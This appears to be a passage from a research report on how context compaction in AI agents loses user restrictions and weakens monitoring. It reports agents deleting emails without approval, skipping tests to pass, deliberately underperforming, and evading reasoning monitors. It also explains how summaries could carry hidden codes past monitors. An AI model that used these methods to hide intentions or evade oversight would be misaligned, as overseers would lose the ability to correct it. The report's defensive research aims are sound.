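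A larger token budget helps against neutral omissions, because when extra tokens barely lower the reward, training gives the model no reason to drop a harmless sentence it already tends to write. Training still favors a rewarded omission, even if length has no effect on the reward. A bonus for keeping the note would work only if it exceeded the 0.5 in reward that the model loses by including it.

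Experiments on agents' behaviour show that rewarding only the outcome does little to make agents follow rules. *RLVP* (2026) compares agents trained only on the outcome with agents that also lost reward for breaking rules that did not affect the outcome. Without the penalty, agents solved the task but broke such rules in nearly every episode. With it, violations fell almost to zero.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model could raise its score by breaking a stated restriction. Before training, it completed the task within its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward reduced this to 25.0%, although the model reached the minimum goal every time. A version that also lost reward for violations stayed within its permissions in 91.7% of attempts.

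*Shortcuts and Boundaries* shows that breaking a restriction can raise a model's score, though neither experiment involved summaries. When it does, a summary that reminds an obedient reader of the restriction will receive less reward than one that leaves it out. The reader may also learn to ignore restrictions, as the trained model did, and then mentioning them would not reduce the reward. The incentive to omit restrictions should therefore be strongest when the reader is frozen and obedient. Freezing the reader makes a private code harder to develop, but it could strengthen this incentive.

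The idea that training rewards agents for leaving information out of their summaries is still a prediction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent in the middle of breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, but they did not test this. The nearest analogy is with the chain of thought. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, training a model only to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe when it is not.

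### What prompted summaries lose

Three studies from 2026 measured what compaction leaves out. The researchers prompted existing models and did not train any of them to summarize, so the results mostly show how models summarize before reward training on summaries.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and asked each of twelve models to compress the history to a tenth of its length. An agent then continued from the original task, the summary and the current state of its files. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

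The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. In most failures, the agent ran out of actions. Some of these failures might have happened even with the full history, because a new attempt can take a longer route than the original.

Chen and colleagues also had a model list the facts needed to continue each task, about 28 on average, and check the summaries for them. The summaries preserved 69.1% of these facts, left out 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. In failed runs where the summary had left out an important fact, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done. An outcome reward can discourage such omissions, because wasted actions make success less likely.

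Chen and colleagues measured the value of a whole summary by letting the agent continue without one. The table gives success rates in percent by the point where compaction happened.

| Task | Agent receives a summary | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding | Yes | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Web search | No | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Web search | Yes | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

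In the search tasks, whose findings exist only in the history, a summary added 26 to 27 points at every stage. In the coding tasks, it added about 14 points at later stages but nothing at the earliest, because the agent could recover much of what it needed from the files. The selection rule predicts this, since a fact the reader can easily recover has a small Δᵢ.

Distortions in a summary can be worse than gaps, because the reader has no sign that anything is wrong. Chen and colleagues call it premature commitment when a summary presents an unresolved hypothesis as a settled conclusion. They found it in 56.7% of cases where the agent stopped early and failed, and in 46.0% of cases where it ran out of actions.

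One task asked about a school with a Latin name that was formed in the 1990s by the merger of a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before compaction, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which formed this way but has a Hebrew name. The original agent kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa. One summary presented Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that read it gave the wrong answer after two actions. Summaries that recorded the doubt about the name led to longer searches, but most of these also failed. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer. Both left other possibilities open, although one of the two agents that read them succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the test question.

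A word such as "unconfirmed" takes only a few tokens, and in this task it could have made the difference between full reward and none. Training on outcomes should therefore discourage premature commitment where a false conclusion causes failure, but it would do less where the checker accepts the false conclusion. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a similar error in Claude Code, whose summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results. Later sessions relied on these results without rechecking them.

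Compaction can also recover overlooked facts. In a search task with 145 rounds of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's summary highlighted two relevant results that the original agent had never opened. The agent that read this summary solved the task in three actions, while the original agent had needed another 49.

One of the twelve models, GLM-5.2, was trained with CompactionRL and came ninth, with 52.0%. This is weak evidence about reward training, because the model was writing for a different reader under a tight length limit, and the comparison did not include a version of GLM-5.2 without that training. The other models' developers may also have rewarded summaries.

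### What happens to users' restrictions

The agent in *CompAct-Bench* always received the original task again. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tested instructions that reach the reader only if they survive compaction. They inserted restrictions and preferences, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17% survived.

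The setup was partly artificial. Wang and colleagues built the chat histories by joining about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first could easily look out of date by the last, even though it said that it applied to the rest of the session. But they also collected 126 constraints that had appeared naturally in bug reports given to coding agents, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them.

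Retention improved with shorter histories, reaching about 90% in one setting at 10,000 tokens. Stronger wording and repetition also helped, but not enough to make retention reliable. The constraints were not especially hard to recognise. A model with 9 billion parameters caught between 90% and 95% of them when asked to read only the user's messages and list any constraints.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment modelled on Summer Yue's lost emails. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the instruction survived (8%).

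When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, which comes close to adding a permission the user never gave.

Losses were smaller in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues studied 44 Claude Code sessions and used a model to identify 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. Requirements for what to build were missing only 6.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for instructions about how to work and 36.8% for limits on what to do or touch. With a second model, the total loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and the broad pattern was the same. Wang and colleagues found that instructions about how to work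 were the least likely to survive.

In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared only in the first message. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and as losses accumulated, the tenth left out 1.93.

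Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. OpenAI had trained an earlier Codex model to work through compaction, and such training might have contributed to the higher figure. But GPT-5.3-Codex was also the oldest model in the study and had the smallest context window, which could also explain the difference.

Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no clear relationship with the number of compactions, even as the rules disappeared. If the same scores were the training reward, dropping the rules would have little effect on the reward, so training would not correct the omission.

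Salle and colleagues could not establish that agents break a rule more often after a summary drops it. Between one compaction and the next, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases when the summary had dropped it and 0.3% when the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents violated 29% of the dropped constraints that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Some agents had also broken the rules before any compaction, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 10 of its 12 runs with violations.

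### Whether optimization causes omissions

To show that optimization causes omissions, researchers have to compare summaries before and after training, or under different rewards. The closest experiments come from outside coding.

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A frozen reader model saw the checklist but not the image, and judged whether the checklist supported a sentence from a radiology report. The model being trained received a reward of 1 if this judgment matched the patient's record and 0 otherwise. During training, software marked every unmentioned finding as absent before the reader saw the checklist. Writing "no fracture" therefore had the same effect on the reward as not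 mentioning fractures, and the reward did not penalize length.

The model mentioned an average of 10.4 findings before training, and 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9 after three training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The reward did not determine how complete the checklist became, much as it did not determine the use of an optional "that" in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. A different model, trained once with the same method, listed a single finding after training.

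Vosoughi and colleagues then subtracted a quarter of the fraction of findings that a checklist left out from its reward, or about 0.02 for each omission. After this change, all three runs produced complete checklists every time, but these were not detectably better at distinguishing patients with a finding from patients without it.

The LinkedIn experiment shows how the form of a reward can affect selection. A frozen reader used each summary to predict whether a person would apply for a particular job. With one reward, the writer earned 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Another reward depended on the reader's confidence. If the person did apply, it was

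*R* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

and if the person did not apply, the sign was reversed. Under the confidence reward, summaries seemed to focus on the person's recent activity and to use little from other sources, such as the person's profile. Arora and colleagues call this a selection effect, and explain that the model favoured the facts that most increased the reader's confidence over those with only a marginal influence.

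Their measurements barely support this observation. The summaries covered 80.1% of the sources under the confidence reward and 80.7% under the simple one, according to a judge model. Accuracy (84.7% and 89.5%) and conciseness (75% and 94%) differed more. One published summary contains the claim that the person's relevance to certain kinds of job is "extremely high", which could raise the reader's confidence without adding any facts. The confidence reward may have encouraged persuasion more than omission.

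A penalty on length should remove neutral items first, including those that an overseer would want to see. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect that reasoning will become harder to monitor, but does not measure their effect. In *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a small experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, penalizing the length of correct mathematics answers made shortcuts more common, but the researchers found no critically bad side effects.

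CompactionRL, which does not penalize length, produced slightly more faithful summaries. An outcome reward therefore does not always increase omissions, at least when the summary can get longer.

### When silence carries information

A reader that knows what the writer usually mentions can learn something from what is missing. Suppose that the agent skips a test in one run out of ten, and that the writer reports the skip with probability *m*. If the summary does not mention a skipped test, the probability that there is one is

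0.1(1 − *m*) / [0.1(1 − *m*) + 0.9]

Let *m* be the probability that a summary reports a skipped test. If *m* = 0.95 and the summary mentions no skipped test, the chance that the agent skipped one is 0.6%, so the omission is good evidence that the agent ran every test. If *m* = 0, the chance is still 10%, and the omission is no evidence either way. If training has lowered *m* without the overseer knowing, the overseer will keep taking such omissions as evidence that every test was run.

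The absence of a routine note can also signal a problem. Suppose that a test is skipped in 10% of runs and the writer never mentions it, but adds "no tests skipped" in 95% of the other runs. If the note is missing, the probability that a test was skipped is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%. A reader trained together with the writer could learn this and leave the test switched off. An outsider would see a summary in plain English, with no false statements or unusual wording.

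Length pressure alone tends to favour the harmless convention of mentioning a test only when it was skipped. If one run in ten skips the test, a 20-token report of the skip adds an average of 2 tokens per summary, while a five-token note in each of the other nine runs adds an average of 4.5. But under the lenient checker, reporting a skipped test also lowers the writer's reward, so the writer may drop both the report and the note, and the reader then couldn't tell from the summary whether the test was run.

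Even frozen readers differ in how they treat findings that a summary doesn't mention. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight models the same checklists, along with statements about findings the checklists left out, such as "no pleural effusion". When these statements agreed with the patient's record, Gemma-3-4B accepted 1% of them, Phi-4-mini accepted 97%, and the model that had served as the reader in training accepted 64%.

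This disagreement affected how much the training seemed to help. Vosoughi and colleagues put the findings in a fixed order and marked the missing ones as absent, as the software had done during training. The measured improvement rose from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points for the reader used in training, but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 for a medical model from another family. Neither change was clear by itself, but chance would not easily explain the difference between them. Telling the readers that unlisted findings were absent did not remove this difference. A similar test with everyday photographs found no such difference, so the problem may not arise in every subject. Where it does, a monitor and the agent that continues the work could draw different conclusions from a line missing from the same summary.

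## What a monitor loses when the history is replaced

After compaction, a monitor that reads only the agent's current context has access to the same information as the agent, namely the summary, the latest turns and whatever the agent looks up again. Even an accurate summary usually leaves out the reasoning behind each step, and that reasoning often reveals misbehaviour. Unlike the agent, a monitor may also have a stored copy of the history. How much it loses depends largely on whether that copy exists and whether the monitor can process all of it.

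### Why monitors read the chain of thought

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run through a fixed number of layers. A result computed in the last layer can't return to the first layer within the same pass, so to build on that result, the model has to write a token and read it in the next pass. Long reasoning therefore has to go through text, which a monitor can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives this as one of two reasons why such monitoring works. The other is that models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning even when told to.

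The argument applies only where the model needs the text. If it could reach the same answer without writing anything, its chain of thought may be a justification made up afterwards. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures of monitoring came from such cases, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when the task requires it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) builds a two-part safety case on a similar idea. The developer would first show that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its chain of thought, then that a monitor can detect any dangerous abilities the chain of thought provides.

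Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a model's reasoning can omit influences on its answer even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. On a difficult medical diagnosis task, they looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

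Their explanation is that a task can require written reasoning even if the property the monitor is looking for does not. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the model has to devote many consecutive forward passes to that property. In the online shop example, repairing `export.py` may take pages of reasoning, while the decision to skip a test takes a sentence at most, so there is little evidence of that decision even before compaction removes it.

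### One intention across a compaction

Suppose that at step 5, just before it skips the test, the agent reasons as follows:

> `test_export_totals` fails because of my change. The user said not to edit tests, but if I mark it as skipped, the next run will show no failures. I'll do that and move on.

The summary turns this into an instruction:

> Keep the test configuration as it is. Look over `export.py`, run the tests and finish.

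The next instance then reasons:

> The summary says to keep the test configuration. I'll check `export.py` and run the tests.

The original reasoning contained an action, a motive and an admission that the action broke a rule. The summary keeps only the action, as an instruction. The second instance never learned the motive, so it isn't hiding anything. A monitor that searches its chain of thought for bad intentions will find none, even though the instance is completing what the first one began. The necessity argument doesn't help either, since following a short instruction requires no reasoning about where it came from.

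The second instance may work out the motive if it opens the test file and sees the skip marker. The monitor could then see the motive again, this time in the second instance's reasoning.

Agents follow summaries closely. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. It could not tell which entries were its own observations and which were the summarizer's inferences, and it treated both as facts. Nous Research's agent Hermes puts a notice before every summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as active instructions. The failures in the paper were mistakes rather than concealed plans, but a bad intention could pass from one instance to the next in the same way.

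A summary can drop the evidence for a belief, just as it can drop a motive. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads several files and concludes that a certain function makes a test fail. A summary can keep that conclusion but omit the observations that the agent, or a monitor, would need to revise it.

*KVMem* (2026) gives a general argument for why no reader can undo this. Let *C*(*H*) be the compacted version of a history *H*. Because compaction discards information, there can be two different histories with

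*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂)

In *H*₁, the agent broke the user's rule by skipping the test. In *H*₂, the user asked it to skip the test. The summary "Keep the test configuration as it is" fits both histories. If they are equally common, a monitor that has only this summary will be right about which one occurred half the time, however capable it is.

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the writer commits to the summary before any later question arrives. It therefore can't choose which facts to keep based on what an investigator will ask.

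### Three monitors on the same task

Three monitors could examine the shop task after the compaction. The first has the full archived log, including the reasoning. The second has only the agent's current context. The third has the user's requests, the tool calls and their results for the whole task, but none of the reasoning.

| What the monitor needs to know | Full archived log | Current context only | Actions only |
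|---|---|---|---|
| The user's rule against editing tests | Yes | Only if the summary repeats it | Yes |
| That the agent skipped the test | Yes | Only if the summary reports it or the agent opens the test file | Yes |
| Why the agent skipped it | Yes, if the agent wrote down its reason | Only if the summary reports it | Only by guessing |
| What the agent is thinking now | Yes | Yes | No |

In this case, the monitor that sees no reasoning does better than the one that can read the agent's latest thoughts, because the edit to the test file is incriminating by itself. Actions are less helpful when the same behaviour could be innocent. If an agent does badly on a test of its abilities, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or held back. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, therefore describes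 action-only monitoring as a floor for oversight that is not sufficient on its own.

A monitor that reads every turn as it happens would have seen step 5 before the compaction and could have raised the alarm then. The main risk for such a monitor is missing a pattern that looks harmless until it connects events from different contexts. Compaction is a bigger problem for a monitor that starts late or a person who investigates after something has gone wrong.

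Whether the full log exists depends on how the model is used. OpenAI tells developers who use its programming interface (API) that they can drop everything before the latest compaction item to keep requests small and fast. OpenAI also monitors its model GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour across several products. But some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the monitoring system cannot join these into a complete trajectory or pause the conversation automatically. If the developer has also dropped the old items, a monitor of such a request would be close to the situation in the middle column of the table.

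Even a complete archive can be too long for a monitor to read in one pass. CompactionRL allows up to 320,000 tokens in a single attempt at a task, so a monitor with a 200,000-token window may have to search the log, read it in pieces or summarize it. Reading in pieces may separate the user's rule from the edit that broke it, and summarizing can lose the same details that the agent lost.

A monitor may fail even when the whole log fits in its context window. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests seven monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. When the record contained nothing that distinguished the two cases, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, as it would for a monitor with only the ambiguous summary above. When the record did contain distinguishing evidence, two monitors that were nearly perfect on short records did barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short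 records did not predict this, so developers have to test each monitor on records as long as those it will read in use.

### The case for watching the summary

Compaction could also make monitoring easier. A 1,000-token summary that replaces 100,000 tokens of history gives a monitor 1% as much to read. A developer who can't run the best available monitor on every step could run it on every summary, and a person could read a summary in a few minutes.

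The summary also limits what a model can carry forward more than the chain of thought does. While an instance is running, it keeps internal results for every token it has read, and it can use them later even if they never appeared in its writing. A text-based harness discards these results at compaction, so the next instance starts from text alone. A plan that spans several contexts must therefore appear in the summary, the latest turns or a file, unless the next instance can work it out again. In one respect, this necessity argument about memory is stronger than the one about reasoning, because getting better at reasoning without writing it down does not help a model recall something it never received.

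Complicated plans are the hardest to hide. By the rough estimate given earlier, even a 150-token plan is too long to conceal in the wording of a 1,000-token summary, so an agent that wants to pass on such a plan would have to write much of it openly or store it elsewhere.

Alternatives to text would be worse for oversight. Taylor and colleagues point out that current systems store memories as text, and that storing them as vectors, lists of numbers without an obvious meaning, could undermine oversight. If developers replaced summaries with vectors, monitors would lose the checkpoint that readable summaries provide.

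The argument works best for information the agent has to pass on. In the shop example, the next instance needs only a seven-word instruction. The summary can leave out the motive, and also the user's rule if the agent can finish without it. A suspicious summary is good grounds for an investigation, but a monitor can conclude little from an innocent-looking one without the history. The agent can also pass information through files. Reading the summary may well be the easiest way to look for long plans, but it is unlikely to reveal broken rules that the agent has no reason to mention.

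### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, so it depends on both the agent and the monitor. If an agent reasons honestly in French and the monitor doesn't know French, the agent is unmonitorable for that monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 monitorability evaluations of three kinds.

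- **Intervention** evaluations change something in the task and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Suppose that a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time, and 85% of the time when a hint points to it. At least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of those hinted answers must be due to the hint, so the monitor should detect its influence at least that often.
- **Process** evaluations use problems with only a few known solutions. One physics question about a fast-moving particle has three, and the monitor has to find evidence of at least one of them in the reasoning.
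- **Outcome-property** evaluations ask about something that a grader can establish independently. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should notice.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.25, regardless of how common the behaviour is. Intervention and process evaluations use adapted versions of the score.

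Under the formula, omissions directly lower the monitor's score. Suppose a monitor sees only summaries and flags a run whenever the summary reports a skipped test. If the writer reports real skips with probability *m* and never reports one by mistake, the score is *m* × 1 = *m*. If training lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.2, the score also falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which is below that of a coin flip, even though every run the monitor flags is still a real violation.

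OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most of the leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. Models were harder to monitor when misbehaving took no thought. In one set of tasks with broken tools, a model could misbehave just by claiming to have done the work, and some of these lies left no sign in its reasoning.

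OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two large reinforcement learning runs. In both, it rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI trained that model to work across compactions but describes no test of whether a monitor could connect events before a compaction with events after it. Two runs are too few to show what longer training would do.

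OpenAI also improved detection by asking a model afterward whether it had done anything improper and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its reply. The gain was larger for models that had reasoned little at first, and smaller when the monitor saw only the reply. This method requires the model to still have its earlier reasoning in context. After a compaction, the current instance can't report a motive it never received, so the monitor has to ask before the compaction or restore the old context from an archive.

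### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, disappeared, except in tests of destructive actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor.

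Astra also has more control over what it writes while thinking. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present. Astra then wrote much less reasoning and was caught less often, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. In some successful attacks, it wrote no reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every successful attack.

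When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to evade detection, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance if Astra tried to hide it.

UK AISI found another reason to doubt the necessity argument. It estimated how long a person would need for the mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without writing out any reasoning: 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can work out more in a single pass has to write down less. Compaction already removes the reasoning that led to a bad instruction in a summary, and the instance that continues from the summary could then follow that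 instruction without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. Critics replied that this does not follow, because an agent can write down the innocent-looking parts of a plan, such as which files the tests cover, and leave out their purpose. A summary is a natural place for such notes.

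Critics also doubted that greater ability alone explained the drop. Some pointed to recurrent depth, in which a model reuses its layers to think for longer without writing. Astra reportedly uses this technique to a small extent. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, Redwood Research called on companies to share evidence about such designs. It warned that hidden recurrence, or agents that communicate through internal numbers instead of text, could quickly make monitoring much harder.

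OpenAI's tests of dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, come closest to the conditions under which compaction matters. In one test, an agent worked through a series of related tasks whose permissions changed. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Longer histories may have made the permissions harder to track, but OpenAI does not report whether compaction contributed. In separate sabotage tests, giving the agent a time budget of 30 simulated minutes did not make it noticeably better at evading monitors.

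No published evaluation appears to measure whether a monitor connects a decision made before a compaction to the resulting act after it. Wang et al. and Salle et al. followed agents across compactions, but they measured what the agents remembered and did, not what a monitor could detect.

### Encryption and learned codes

When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, the developer gets back an encrypted item that carries key state and reasoning into the next run. OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Encryption differs from the learned private language that some researchers fear, because the two prevent different people from reading the content.

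| Form of the summary | Can the customer read it? | Can the provider read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text, encrypted | No | Yes, after decryption |
| Learned code | Only by working out the code | Only by working out the code |
| Learned code, encrypted | No | Only by working out the code |

Encrypted content can't be read without the key. OpenAI's systems must be able to decrypt the item for the model to use it in the next request, so the company could in principle let its own monitors inspect the contents. A learned code has no key and exists only in the behavior of the models that write and read it, so the company that trained them would have to decipher it like anyone else.

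OpenAI's description does not specify whether the decrypted item is ordinary prose, shorthand or something other than text. Customers cannot check, and neither can outside researchers who want to know whether training has changed the language. A customer can still monitor the agent's actions and archive earlier messages, but cannot read the one short item that carries most long-range information and depends on OpenAI to monitor it.

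### What a better reader could repair

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divide a monitor's errors into two parts. Their analysis concerns the chain of thought, but the same mathematics can describe a monitor that reads a summary. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the text the monitor reads, *O* what the agent does next, and *Y* the property of interest, such as whether the agent breaks a rule. The agent's real behaviour is *π*, and the monitor's prediction of it is *q*. The correct way to judge an output is *g*, and the monitor's way is *v*. The monitor's total error, *ε*, is then at most

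average KL[*π*(*O* | *X*, *Z*) ‖ *q*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)] + average KL[*g*(*Y* | *X*, *O*) ‖ *v*(*Y* | *X*, *O*)]

where the KL divergence compares the monitor's probabilities with the correct ones. The first term is the information gap, the monitor's failure to understand what the text will lead the agent to do. The second is the elicitation error, its failure to judge that behaviour correctly. The monitor's accuracy differs from that of the best possible monitor of the same text by at most √(2*ε*), so a total error of 0.005 guarantees that it is within 10 percentage points.

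Suppose that "reviewed" has come to mean "skipped". On reading that `test_export_totals` has been reviewed, the agent leaves the test off 95% of the time, but an outside monitor expects this only 5% of the time. The information gap is

0.95 ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65

If a monitor predicts the agent's actions using the agent's own weights, the information gap is zero because *q* equals *π*. The developer would need the exact version of the model that reads the summary, since separately trained copies can diverge. Using the agent's weights this way would work for shorthand and many hidden messages.

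Now suppose the monitor correctly predicts that the test will stay off, but gives only a 50% chance that this breaks the user's rule, when it certainly does. The information gap is zero and the elicitation error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Using the agent's weights would not help, but clearer instructions or a monitor with better judgment might. Anwar and colleagues expect this kind of error to dominate with current models, which are not very good at hiding their reasoning. Their examples include monitors that accept a misleading excuse or obey instructions planted in the text.

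Neither term measures omissions, because both compare the monitor with the best possible monitor of the same text, which also does worse when a fact is missing. Anwar and colleagues show that reading *Z* can improve the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information *Z* provides about *Y* beyond what the prompt contains. If a summary reveals nothing about the broken rule, both *I* and the improvement are zero.

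The analysis also assumes that the prompt and the output are enough to decide whether the agent misbehaved, which may not be true after a compaction. Leaving the test off is a violation only because the user said not to edit tests, and the compaction may have removed that instruction from the context. If it is gone, even a more capable monitor can't recover it without a stored copy of the history or its own record from before the compaction.

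## Testing what a summary carries

A monitor that reads a summary can judge only what the text appears to mean. An auditor can also reword the summary, replace one of its sentences, give it to another model, or compare what the agent does with the summary to what it would have done with its full history. These tests need extra runs of the agent, so they suit a sample of saved summaries better than live monitoring.

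### Rewording the summary

The paraphrase test uses a summary and a copy of the agent's files from the moment of compaction. A separate model rewords the summary, keeping its meaning and approximate length. The reader then continues the task several times from the original and several times from the paraphrase, and the auditor compares the success rates. If the choice of words or the order of two file names carried a message, the rewording should remove it, and the reader should succeed less often.

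*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (Hristov, 2026) shows what such a result looks like, although its experiment paraphrased agents' earlier reasoning, not summaries. The agents worked on planning problems, such as choosing a rescue plan within limits on cost and risk while tools supplied new data. Each paraphrase had 90% to 110% as many words as the original. Agents gave exactly the right answer in 68 of 69 runs with the original reasoning and in 59 of 69 with the paraphrase.

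That is a fall from 98.6% to 85.5%, or 13.0 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.986 × 0.014 / 69 + 0.855 × 0.145 / 69) ≈ 0.045

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.130 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 4 to 22 points.

This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they probably were not. In Hristov's main experiment, each history supplied three pairs of runs. If that was also true here, the 69 pairs came from 23 histories. In the worst case, where the three runs from a history always turn out alike, the interval would widen to between −2 and 28 points. The fall is probably real, but a few badly paraphrased histories could account for it.

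The 13 points may be due to the paraphrases losing details that the agents needed. They are not evidence of a code, since Hristov did not train the models to write for a later instance and nothing else about the histories suggested one.

Two of Hristov's other rewrites did much less harm. In one, the rewriting model had to shorten the reasoning but keep every relevant fact, number and doubt, and a judge model rejected rewrites that failed to do this. The agents succeeded in 165 of 174 runs with the original text and 166 of 174 with the rewrite. In the other, turning terse notes into full sentences changed the result from 58 successes in 60 runs to 56. The three experiments used different histories, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on the quality of the paraphrase. Two people checked 12 of the rewrites that the judge had accepted, and one of them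 found a problem in two and was unsure about a third.

### Separating lost detail from a code

The control that separates the two explanations is to let an unrelated model continue from both versions. If the paraphrase dropped a fact that the original stated plainly, both readers should do worse. If it removed a code, only the reader that knew the code should do worse. The auditor therefore subtracts one fall from the other:

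*D* = (fall for the agent's own model) − (fall for the unrelated model)

The table shows two invented results, with success rates in percent.

| Cause of the fall | Own model, original | Own model, paraphrase | Unrelated model, original | Unrelated model, paraphrase | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost detail | 80 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 0 |
| Code | 80 | 65 | 70 | 69 | 14 |

A model may also perform better with its own phrasing, even without a code. The auditor can check for this by repeating the whole test on the version of the model from before reward training. If *D* is close to zero for that version and large for the trained one, the training probably caused the difference.

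An auditor who measures only success rates can miss a message. In the online shop example, the order of two file names encoded an instruction to leave a test switched off. A reader that missed this instruction might switch the test back on and repair `export.py`, and a lenient checker would pass the work either way. The auditor should therefore also record what the reader does, such as whether it switches the test back on. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) shows that some encodings survive paraphrase, so an unchanged result after paraphrasing does not rule out a hidden message.

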